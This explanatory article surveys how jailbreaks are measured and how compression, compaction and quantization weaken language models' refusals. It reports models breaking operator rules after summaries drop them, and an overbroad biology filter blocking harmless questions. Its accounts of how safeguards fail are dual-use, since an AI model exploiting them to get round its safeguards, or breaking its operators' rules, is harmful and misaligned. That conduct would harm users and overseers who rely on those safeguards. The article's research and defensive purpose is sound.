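# Dual-use risks of research on jailbreaks and safety-filter bypass in language models

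## What safety filters and jailbreaks are, and what dual use means

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to people's requests. The knowledge that lets a model explain a blood test or find a fault in a program could also help someone make a weapon or break into a network, so the companies that run the strongest models add safeguards to prevent harmful answers. Research can weaken those safeguards. Some researchers test them for flaws, and a published account of a flaw is as useful to an attacker as to the engineer who has to fix it. Others weaken safeguards unintentionally while working on a different problem, such as making a model cheaper to run.

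### From request to answer

Developers do not trust any one safeguard to hold, so they stack several. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which describes the protections on a model the company released in June 2026, calls this "defense in depth". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar stack of trained refusals in the model, classifiers around it, and detection of abuse after the fact.

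If a nursing student asks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 what a raised white-cell count on a lab report means, a safety classifier (or safety filter) checks the question first. This is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads prompts or replies and blocks those it classifies as harmful. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, these classifiers screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering content, and flagged prompts never reached Fable 5.

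In June the filter would probably have blocked the student's question. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026), and the press noticed within a day (for example, The News International, *Why Anthropic's Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions*, 2026). The student would still have got an answer, because the system passed certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

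Such a blunt filter makes more sense given how hard it is to tell harmless biology requests from dangerous ones. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and a request for help with that can look much the same whoever sends it. Anthropic chose to block far too much at first, including a safety margin of probably harmless requests, and to narrow the filter later. In August it rewrote the rules the classifier learns from and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic wanted to let through everyday topics such as lab results, so from August on the student's question would most likely have reached Fable 5.

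The model's response to a question depends on its training, which Nguyen and Lin (2026) describe in two phases in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* In pre-training, a model learns language and facts about the world from a large body of text. In a later phase, which researchers call alignment, developers train it on examples or human feedback until it declines harmful requests. This learned behavior is called refusal. Alignment does not erase what the model learned in pre-training, so anything that disrupts refusal can expose that knowledge. The model has no reason to refuse a question about white cells, so it answers.

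A classifier can check the reply as well as the question. Because classifiers are separate from the model, a developer can change them quickly without changing the model. For example, Anthropic trained and deployed a new one for cybersecurity within three weeks of Fable 5's launch. OpenAI also uses classifiers that work on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

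The last layer works after the student has read the answer. At launch, Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and replies for 30 days. According to InfoQ (2026), a software news site, the company did this because some misuse shows only as a pattern across many requests. Anthropic deletes the records afterwards unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires them. It has since loosened the rule. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* allows eligible customers to go without retention until a new system that stores the data on the customer's side is ready. OpenAI also monitors who is asking, and its model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk.

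Toxicity filters are safety classifiers that score text for abusive or hateful language. They are older than most of what this section covers and serve a different purpose. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. It takes a short text without any context and returns a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that it is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to remove text from training data in 29 of the papers and to evaluate language models in 61, mostly by scoring their output. In language-model research, then, the filter has been used mostly to prepare training data or test models, and less often to screen what passes between a model and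 its users.

It is also a poor measure of safety in general, because a polite request for help with fraud is not toxic in Jigsaw's sense. Hartmann and colleagues report that the service misses hateful remarks that depend on background knowledge, and that an early version scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw also retrained it without notice. When other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements.

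### Jailbreaks, and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the glossary of the US standards agency NIST, includes intent in its definition of a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user, meant to get round restrictions on its output. It classes jailbreaks under "misuse enablement". The same glossary defines red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in a system by testing it, often with an attacker's methods.

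A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behavior, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because whoever has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request. Anthropic adds a milder category, in which a prompt gets past the classifier but obtains only something that was probably harmless. The company placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June 2026 in this category. It also acknowledged that making any model completely jailbreak-proof is probably impossible.

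Studies of jailbreaks often report a refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and an attack success rate, which is the share for which a bypass yields the forbidden output. A refusal rate of 90% does not necessarily mean an attack success rate of 10%. A model may fail to refuse and still give a reply too vague or confused to help anyone, or a safety classifier may stop a request that the model would have answered.

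OpenAI's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's collection of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't estimate how often misuse would succeed in practice, because ordinary requests differ from prompts designed to break the model, and deployed models have other safeguards around them.

The choice of test questions matters just as much. Nguyen and Lin gave three sets of harmful requests to the same small open model, a version of Mistral 7B, before modifying it. It refused about 21% of one set, 29% of another and 43% of the third. A refusal rate is therefore informative mainly when it compares a model's responses to the same questions before and after a change. Even then, each response has to be classified as a refusal or not, and in most of this work another AI model does the classifying.

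A model can also refuse too much. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) report both the refusal rate and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Judged by its refusal rate alone, a model that declined everything would look perfectly safe.

### The refusal direction

Researchers partly understand how models represent refusal internally. As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Requests that the model refuses tend to fall in a different region of this space from requests that it answers. The refusal direction is the line from one group's average position to the other's. How far a new request lies along that line is a fair guide to whether the model will refuse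 it.

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction of this sort governs refusal, and that shifting a model's activations along it makes the model refuse more or less. Joad and colleagues find this account incomplete. They gathered eleven sets of prompts that models decline or should decline for different reasons, including crime, hate speech, missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities, and computed a direction for each set. The directions were related but far from identical, with most pairs scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same direction.

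Yet pushing a model along any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones too. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, from citing a policy to asking for more detail. So the single direction seems to be a decent summary of whether a model refuses, but a bad one of how it refuses. The evidence comes from three fairly small open models, and Joad and colleagues present their interventions as a test of what the directions represent, without claiming to have established the cause of refusal.

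### Dual use and misuse

In the broad sense, something is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Misuse occurs when someone uses it for the harmful ones. Anthropic uses "dual use" in this broad sense for biology, and adds that the line between beneficial and harmful uses is not always easy to draw. European Union trade law defines dual-use goods more narrowly, as those with both civilian and military applications. That definition fits few projects in language research, where the harm is more often fraud or harassment than war.

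The literature on language research departs from this division. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) define dual use as the malicious reuse of research products that their makers developed without harmful intent. They deliberately exclude harms that nobody intended, such as the gender bias that a translation system picks up from its data. Hovy and Spruit had earlier defined dual use as the unintended consequences of research, which excluded malicious reuse.

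Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) distinguish dual use from misuse in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, and they recorded the two separately when they surveyed 80 papers on the security of language technology. They define dual use as the ability of the same model to serve legitimate and illegitimate purposes, and misuse as the violation of the model's intended purpose. In their view, Kaffee and colleagues' definition describes misuse.

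The separation seems the better choice for research that involves safeguards. A technique that could weaken refusal has that property from the day it is published, but under the definition in *Thorny Roses* it is not dual use until a malicious person uses it. Neither definition handles accidents well. If a method weakens refusal and nobody has noticed, no one has misused it, and its makers have no reason to think it has a harmful use.

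### Two kinds of overlap

Research can help weaken safeguards in two ways. The more familiar is the study of bypasses, in which researchers look for weaknesses so that someone can fix them. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic responded with a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says it and its partners aim to find the major jailbreaks before malicious users do. Everyone involved in this kind of research knows that a finding describes a weakness, and they argue about whom to tell, when, and in how much detail.

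The other overlap arises in research with different aims, such as efficiency, prompting or the inner workings of models. Some of this research weakens safeguards as a side effect. Nguyen and Lin studied context compression, which encodes a long input into a shorter internal form so that it takes less computation to process. They found that models refused fewer harmful requests when they received the whole request in compressed form, even though nobody had worded the prompts to trick them. Nguyen and Lin call the effect jailbreaking, but it would not meet NIST's definition, which requires an attack. Other work does no damage by itself but could help someone who wants to cause it. Research on the refusal direction is an example, since knowing where a model represents refusal is useful for both strengthening and weakening it.

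This second overlap is easier to miss, in part because few people look for it. Developers of compression methods usually test whether the shortened text keeps its meaning and whether the model still does its tasks well, but Nguyen and Lin note that these developers have paid little attention to safety. Ethical review may also miss the problem, because a researcher who uses Kaffee and colleagues' definition will ask who might maliciously reuse a method but may never ask what the method does on its own. Lent and colleagues found their papers by searching for the names of attack types, which is a sensible way to study security research but would miss an efficiency paper that mentions no attack.

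The fault is also hard to notice in daily use. In the compression experiments, the models still answered harmless questions almost exactly as before. Three of the four compressed models refused none of them, and the fourth refused about 3%. A developer who tested such a system with ordinary requests would find it cheaper to run and just as helpful. The developer would have to send harmful requests to discover that it no longer refused some of them.

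## How compressing a model's input can weaken refusal

A language model reads its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token takes computation and memory. An application that gives the model long reports or pages of search results therefore uses much of its computation and memory on reading them. Context compression reduces both by having a second model, the encoder, turn the long text into a much shorter series of vectors, or lists of numbers. The main model, called the decoder in this setup, then works from the vectors instead of the text.

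### What the encoder learns to keep

Developers train the encoder to compress a passage into vectors, from which the decoder tries to reproduce the passage without seeing the original. Training adjusts the encoder only to reduce the difference between the original and the copy. After enough rounds, the vectors hold nearly all of the passage's meaning. Nguyen and Lin point out that this training includes no safety examples and no penalty for vectors that fail to trigger a refusal.

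Compression can weaken refusal because refusal doesn't depend only on what a request means. The decoder learned to refuse requests written in ordinary text, and compressed vectors are a different kind of input. They may convey the same request without producing the activations that go with a refusal.

Suppose the encoder turns a request x into vectors m, and is trained so that the decoder can recover x from m. Whether the decoder refuses depends on the activations h that m produces, especially on how far they lie along the refusal direction. Many different versions of m would let the decoder recover the same x, but they may produce different activations, and the training doesn't favor the versions that lead to a refusal. Near-perfect recovery of x therefore shows that m contains the request's information, but doesn't show how the decoder will respond to it.

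A different training goal can make a compressor useful for safety. In *SecurityLingua*, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained one on about 221,000 examples to keep only the words in a prompt that convey its real intention. They gave the model this short version alongside the original, and report that it resisted jailbreaks at least about as well as it did with existing defenses, with far less overhead. Because the model also saw the original, the experiment doesn't show whether a model could refuse reliably from the short version alone.

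### Refusals before and after compression

Nguyen and Lin, who presented at the Canadian Conference on Artificial Intelligence in May 2026, tested what happens when the decoder has only the compressed version of the input. With another model's help, they wrote 624 prompts, half of them harmful. Many of the harmless prompts had a harmful counterpart on the same subject. For example, one prompt asked how the police detect fraud, and its counterpart asked for help committing it. They used half of the prompts to develop a repair and reported results on the other half, which contains 156 harmful requests.

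Nguyen and Lin tried two compression designs. The In-Context Autoencoder produces a fixed number of vectors, while the ARC-Encoder produces more vectors for longer texts. They ran each design with two open models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from the French company Mistral. They also used HarmBench and AdvBench, two public collections of harmful requests for testing safeguards. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused before and after compression.

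| Model and compression design | Own prompts | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2, In-Context Autoencoder | 62.8 → 10.9 | 57.5 → 16.5 | 62.7 → 20.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, In-Context Autoencoder | 97.4 → 85.9 | 99.0 → 77.0 | 99.6 → 91.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, ARC-Encoder | 20.5 → 9.0 | 28.5 → 23.5 | 42.9 → 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Encoder | 96.2 → 36.5 | 84.0 → 47.5 | 93.5 → 70.2 |

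Refusals fell in all twelve comparisons, by 5 to 60 percentage points. Nguyen and Lin conclude that the problem lies in this kind of compression and not in one particular design. The consistent direction supports them, but the size of the drop would be hard to predict. With the same design, Llama 2 kept most of its refusals and Mistral v0.2 lost most, so the choice of model clearly matters. The effect of the design is harder to judge because no model received both designs. Nguyen and Lin also had to train the ARC encoders further to work with these chat models, because the encoders had been made for models without chat training.

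Nguyen and Lin used Google's open model Gemma 3 27B to label which replies were refusals, choosing an open model so that others could repeat the measurement. If Gemma's labels are right, the rise in useful harmful answers is at most the drop in refusals, since a reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless.

### A measurement along the refusal direction

To find out what had changed inside the models, Nguyen and Lin built a diagnostic from uncompressed prompts. For each layer they fitted a simple statistical classifier that predicts, from the activations at the end of a prompt, whether the model will refuse it. The classifier gives each activation a weight, and the weights together form a vector w, which serves as that layer's refusal direction. The score of a new prompt with activations h is

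s = w · h

which means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. A high score means that the prompt looks, to that layer, like the ones the model refuses.

They applied the diagnostic to the two models with the In-Context Autoencoder. Harmful requests that the models refused in plain text scored well above zero in every layer. After compression, harmful requests scored below zero, and in most layers their scores were close to those of prompts that the models answer.

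Nguyen and Lin call this direct evidence of the mismatch between the two kinds of training. It fits their account, but the score seems to be a poor measure of refusal when the input is compressed. Llama 2's average score also fell below zero, yet the model still refused 86% of the harmful requests in their own set. The classifier was trained only on ordinary text, so part of the drop may simply reflect how unusual compressed input is for the model.

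### Putting the signal back

If compression weakens a signal that leads to refusal, then adding the signal back should restore refusal. Nguyen and Lin tested this with a method they call Memory Steering. They compressed each prompt twice, once unchanged and once with a refusal cue attached, and averaged the difference between the two results. For a new request, a small classifier estimates how likely each compressed vector is to carry harmful intent. The method then adds the averaged difference to the vectors before the decoder reads them, adding more where the estimate is higher. It does not require retraining the decoder.

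At the highest strength tested, Mistral v0.2 refused 57.5% of the HarmBench requests, the same as without compression, and 81.2% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 62.7% without compression. Llama 2 refused 97.5% on HarmBench and 100% on AdvBench. The method seems to make the models more likely to refuse in general, by an amount that happens to be close to what compression took away. It probably does not recover what the encoder lost, since Mistral exceeded its original refusal rate on AdvBench.

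The small classifier keeps that push from affecting harmless requests. With it, the models refused almost none of them; without it, they refused many, especially Llama 2. This result may be the paper's best evidence that meaning survives compression while refusal does not. The classifier's only input was the compressed vectors, yet it could identify which ones carried harmful intent. The encoder had therefore preserved that information, and the decoder mostly failed to act on it.

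Memory Steering did little visible harm to ordinary answers. On harmless prompts, the automatic judge rated the steered reply as good as the unsteered one or better in at least 79% of comparisons. But both replies came from compressed input, so this doesn't show how they compare with the original model's replies. Memory Steering also needs a fixed number of vectors, so it can't repair the ARC-Encoder, under which Llama 3.1 lost more than half of its refusals on Nguyen and Lin's own prompts.

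### Documents, requests and summaries

The most important limit on these results is that Nguyen and Lin compressed the user's entire request. Systems with context compression usually compress a long document and leave the question about it as ordinary text, so the model still reads the question in the form it learned to refuse. Nguyen and Lin describe their setup as a stress test. It matches a system in which an earlier stage passes on only compressed vectors, and they did not measure refusal in the more common arrangement. The models they tested are also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and date from 2023 and 2024. The results show that the failure can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens in current products.

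Many current products shorten their input in another way. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI mostly rely on context compaction, a term used by Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. When the input approaches the model's limit, the software has a model summarize the work so far, discards the original and continues from the summary. The summary is ordinary text, so one would expect trained refusals to work better on it than on an encoder's output.

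In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven recent models rules to follow during a long task and later asked them to break the rules. No model broke any while the rules were in view. After one round of compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, the models broke company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, in 50% of trials. Violations rose by only 6 points for norms that models already learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The cause was easier to find than in the encoder experiments. In a check on five of the models, none broke a rule that the summary had kept, but they broke 38% of those it had dropped. Chen brought violations back to zero by storing the rules separately and reinserting them after each summary.

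Salle and colleagues found the same weakness in longer and more realistic work. On a programming benchmark, the first summary dropped about a third of the rules against cheating. In records of real coding sessions, instructions about how to work or what to leave alone disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. For the two models with the longest input limits that gave usable results, benchmark scores hardly depended on how early compaction began, so a developer who watched only the scores would have missed the lost rules.

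### The key-value cache

Developers can also compress a model's internal record of its input, called the key-value cache, without changing the text. In every layer, the model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. To produce the next word, it compares a third vector, the query, with all the keys and combines the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. This weighting is called attention. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model stores them in the cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and for long inputs it can take up most of the memory.

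One way to shrink the cache is to store each number less precisely, but this can weaken refusal. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) reports that one model lost 15% of its refusals while a standard measure of text quality barely changed. Another way is to drop some entries altogether. Compressors usually keep the tokens that have received the most attention, on the theory that these are the most important to the model's output.

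Attention is a reasonable guide to which parts of a prompt a task needs, but it can miss the parts that matter for safety. According to *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025), common methods drop some of the instructions in a prompt more than others, and the model then fails to follow the ones that lost the most. Something similar may happen with harmful requests. Ni and Lao (2026) suggest in *AnchorKV* that a compressor sometimes discards the words that would have led to a refusal, because other words in the prompt drew more attention.

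Tests of this effect on Llama 3.1 8B used an automated jailbreak method, with ten random seeds for each test. When Mistral NeMo generated the attacks, the success rate averaged 0.30 with the full cache and 0.63 with the compressed one. When Llama generated the attacks on itself, the rise was much smaller, from 0.44 to 0.51.

Ni and Lao tried to prevent this with AnchorKV, which applies the idea of the refusal direction to the keys. They averaged the keys of harmful prompts and those of harmless prompts separately, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction that indicates harm. This direction separated the two kinds almost perfectly on prompts they had held back. The compressor scores each token by attention as before, but subtracts a penalty if the token's key points towards harm.

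With a well-chosen penalty, attack success on the compressed model fell from 0.68 to 0.13. The uncompressed model was never as easy to break as the compressed model was without the penalty, and its attack success averaged 0.30. The improvement over the uncompressed model is therefore 0.17, and about two thirds of the 0.55 drop came from undoing damage caused by compression. This comparison is rough because the 0.68 and 0.13 come from a single seed.

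It is also unclear why the repair works. The penalty makes the compressor more likely to drop words associated with harm, yet Ni and Lao attribute the original problem to the loss of such words. Their experiments don't resolve this, but they do show that a stronger penalty isn't always safer. With a very strong one, attack success rose to 0.78, higher than without the repair. Ni and Lao think the compressor had by then removed too much of the prompt for the model to follow it.

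Ordinary performance fell only slightly on average. Across 16 tasks with long texts, the model scored 49.2 with its full cache, 47.6 after compression and 46.6 with the repair. The repair itself thus lowered the average by about one point, though one question-answering task lost four. *RAVEL-KV* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of such averages. It compared about 28,000 answers from a Mistral model under several ways of compressing the cache, and in 16% of the compressed cases the answer lost more quality than the paper's chosen limit.

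A more serious doubt concerns how Ni and Lao counted successful attacks. They searched each reply for stock phrases such as "I apologize" and treated a reply without one as a success. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, show that this method can badly undercount refusals when the cache is compressed, because the model may keep refusing in less formulaic language. They sent 200 harmful requests, each after a long stretch of neutral text, to a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. By keyword count, compression cut refusals from 98.0% to 80.5%. A trained classifier applied to the same replies gave refusal rates of 99.0% before compression and 99.5% after. A human annotator reviewed the 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed and agreed with the classifier on 53.

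Some of the rise that Ni and Lao measured may therefore be a change of wording, and some of the later fall may be the return of stock apologies. The size of this effect is unknown because Chen and colleagues tested a different model and used plain harmful requests instead of jailbreaks. Wording also doesn't explain all the losses in Chen and colleagues' study, because the classifier's count fell too, from 97.0% to 92.5%, on requests from the official HarmBench set.

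## How shrinking a model's weights changes what it refuses

Developers can shrink a model by changing its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights store everything the model has learned, including its tendency to refuse harmful requests, so changing them can also change what it refuses.

### Why phones and laptops run untested copies

A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, which is more memory than most phones and many laptops have free. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so a 4-bit copy is about a quarter of the size.

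Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so four-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest one. If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, the values are 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, a rounding error of −0.034, and no weight in the group moves by more than 0.05. Eight bits can represent 256 values, so no weight moves by more than about 0.003.

Pruning removes weights altogether. Some methods set individual weights to zero, usually those that seem to matter least to the output, and others remove whole layers. Pruning does not always save storage or time. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, found that zeroing individual weights saved neither on the Apple hardware they used.

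Developers usually run their safety tests on the full-size model. Kaya (2026) writes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the version on a phone or laptop is usually a 4-bit copy, often made by a third party with a single command. Whoever makes the copy tends to check that it is nearly as capable as the original, but to assume that it still refuses the same requests.

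### Audits that disagree

Researchers who have tested that assumption disagree. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found that every quantization method they tried made models less safe. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found no such pattern. They had five linguists rate a Llama model's answers to 1,067 risky questions. The linguists rated 90.6% of the original's answers as safe, compared with 90.8% for a 4-bit copy and 78.8% for a 2-bit copy. Part of the 2-bit copy's decline came from gibberish and repetition, which rose from 0.7% to 6.3% of answers, but unsafe answers also rose, from 7.4% to 13.5%.

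The best method also depended on the model. In automatic ratings by another AI model, one 4-bit method left Llama's share of safe answers at 93% but cut Mistral's from 85% to 76%. Another lowered Llama's share by almost four points and Mistral's by less than two, so someone who tested only Llama would have chosen the worse of the two methods for Mistral.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models with up to seven billion weights. Some copies' refusal rates differed from the original's by up to 57 points, according to an AI judge's labels, but no copy in one common 4-bit format differed by more than 3. Kadadekar's checks still rejected one of the six copies in that format, and for one copy a keyword count of refusals differed from the judge's by 65 points.

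Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, conclude that compression systematically weakens safeguards, but their counts are mixed. They sent 100 harmful prompts to six models and to compressed copies of each. The six 4-bit copies differed from the originals in 80 cases, and in 34 of these the copy answered a prompt that the original had refused. The other 46 must have changed from an answer to a refusal, so the 4-bit copies refused slightly more often overall. The evidence for both conclusions is weak because the keyword detector counted any reply containing a word like "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal.

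### A paired comparison, worked through

Kaya investigated why audits disagree, using three chat models with three to four billion weights: Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each original and its copies received the same prompts and always chose the most likely next word, so each version gave the same text when run twice. An AI judge labeled whether each reply did what the prompt asked. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting data.

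In the main test, Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. Refusal is weakest in this situation, so any damage from quantization should be easiest to detect. Kaya doesn't present the test as a realistic picture of misuse.

Qwen2.5-3B and its 4-bit copy each received 562 harmful requests. Both gave a harmful reply to 68 of them, and neither did to 393. The original alone gave a harmful reply to 33, and the copy alone to a further 68. The harmful rates were therefore

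original: (68 + 33) / 562 = 18.0%

copy: (68 + 68) / 562 = 24.2%

and the rate rose by (68 − 33) / 562, or 6.2 percentage points. The share of labels that changed was (68 + 33) / 562, or 18.0%, which equals the original's harmful rate only by coincidence. Changes in opposite directions cancel in the rate but add up in the share of changed labels, so the second figure can be large while the first stays at zero.

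The table gives the same calculation for all three models. Some of the counts follow from percentages that Kaya reports.

| Copy | Became harmful | Became harmless | Labels changed | Change in harmful rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | 68 | 33 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 52 | 52 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | 18 | 27 | 8.0% | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit | 29 | 25 | 9.6% | +0.7 |
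| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 25 | 32 | 10.1% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8-bit | 5 | 12 | 3.0% | −1.2 |

The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B changed more labels than the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, yet it was exactly as likely as its original to give a harmful reply. By Kaya's measure, the 8-bit copies predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, but they still changed up to a tenth of the labels. Many replies in this test were close to the boundary between complying and refusing. A tiny change in the weights can alter an early word, which then shapes the rest of the reply.

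Labels change even without compression. When Kaya had the original Qwen2.5-3B pick each word partly at random, as chat products usually do, two runs disagreed on 15.1% of the prompts. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B's outcomes changed for 5% of prompts with the least randomness and 24% with more. Changed labels alone therefore don't show that quantization had an effect.

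The changes lean in one direction, which is the evidence of a real effect. The 101 changes for the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B split 68–33. If each had been a coin toss, the split would usually have been between 40–61 and 61–40. Kaya calculates that a split at least as uneven as 68–33 would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time, after correcting for the three models tested.

Kaya also read a sample of the replies without knowing which version had written them. Among the 101 pairs that the judge had labeled differently, Kaya judged only the copy's reply harmful in 34 and only the original's in 9, and gave both replies the same label in the other 58. This again shows that single labels are unstable. When Kaya weighted the whole sample to represent all 562 prompts, the estimated shift was 19.4 points, with a plausible range from 6 to 33. Most of that estimate must come from a few sampled pairs, each representing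 about 16 prompts, so the human labels are much better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size.

### A shift in the opposite direction

In another test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts from a public collection and wrote their replies from the first word. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the prompts, and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. 54 prompts worked only on the original, and 13 worked only on the copy. Neither Qwen model showed a clear shift.

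The quantized copy of Llama-3.2-3B also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5% for the original. It seems to refuse more often because of the style, without being better at recognizing harm, so this doesn't mean that quantization made the model safer. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance, and it covers only 210 prompts.

The results for Qwen3-4B show that early tests can overstate an effect. Its 4-bit copy complied 10 percentage points more often than the original on the 200 prompts that Kaya used to develop the test, but only 3.8 points more often on the 400 new prompts, a difference that was no longer significant after correction.

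### Does any error of the same size do this?

Quantization might have exposed a weakness in the model that any disturbance of the weights would expose, in which case the direction of the shift wouldn't depend on the details of the rounding. To test this, Kaya made artificial errors of the same overall size as the real rounding errors, some by shuffling the real errors and others from random numbers. Kaya also reversed the sign of the real error, so that every weight rounded up now moved down by the same amount, and separately tried the real error at half strength.

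The table shows how much each of these changed the compliance rate, in percentage points. It covers only the two cases where quantization had produced a shift.

| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
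| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The effects of the shuffled and random errors averaged close to zero, and reversing the real error appeared to reverse its effect. Kaya concludes that both shifts depended on the specific pattern of the rounding error, not its size. The case is fairly strong for Qwen2.5-3B, since none of the six artificial errors moved it by more than 3 points. It is weaker for Llama-3.2-3B, because single artificial errors moved that model by up to 7 points in either direction and the effects of the three shuffled ones averaged about half the real shift. Six artificial errors are too few to show how unusual the real one was.

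If Kaya is right, we should expect audits to disagree. Each quantization method rounds a model's weights in its own way, so two copies with the same number of bits can behave differently. In Kaya's tests, another 4-bit method reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B. The common format that had done well in Kadadekar's audit shifted neither model, though it still changed 12% to 16% of the labels.

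### Why a stable score can hide changed answers

The same cancellation makes ordinary benchmarks a poor check on a compressed model. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested a small reward model, a type of model that scores other models' answers so that developers can train on the better ones. They gave it 2,985 pairs of answers and counted how often it scored the better one higher. Its accuracy was 88.41% before 4-bit quantization and 88.38% after, but its ranking had changed for 119 pairs, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better.

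Most of the changes were in close decisions. Let m be the gap between the original model's scores for two answers, and σ the typical amount by which quantization disturbs that gap. If the disturbance behaves like ordinary random noise, the chance that the preference flips is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A tie flips half the time, a gap of σ about 16% of the time, and a gap of 2σ about 2% of the time. In all 30 combinations of scoring model and quantization method that Shewale and colleagues tested, at least 89% of the flips had gaps below 2σ. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in every one, so it is a better guide to which decisions are fragile than to how many will change. Larger models made fewer close decisions and so changed less.

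*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) gives a similar account of AI agents, in which quantization mostly produces more of the mistakes that a model already made. Both accounts treat the effect of quantization as noise that averages to about zero. Kaya's results suggest that this may not hold for refusal, because a quantized model applies the same fixed set of rounding errors to every prompt and can therefore push many close decisions the same way.

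Kadadekar's audit shows that a quality check can miss a large drop in refusals. In nine copies, text quality fell by less than 2 points or even rose, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points on an automatic count. In the worst case, the quality score rose by 8 points. A second AI model relabeled a large sample of the replies, and none of the nine cases changed category, but no human checked the replies.

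Developers also cannot rely on the refusal direction to tell whether quantization has changed what a model refuses. Kadadekar found that this direction was nearly the same in every quantized copy examined as in the original, including copies that had lost many refusals. Kaya measured how far each model's activations lay along the direction and found that they had shifted the expected way in the copies whose behavior changed, but also in some copies whose behavior had not.

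### Pruning and refusal

Pruning can do more obvious damage. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small models. The models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and between 29% and 51% afterwards. They also lost nearly all their ability to solve arithmetic problems or call software tools, so a developer would almost certainly have noticed that something was wrong.

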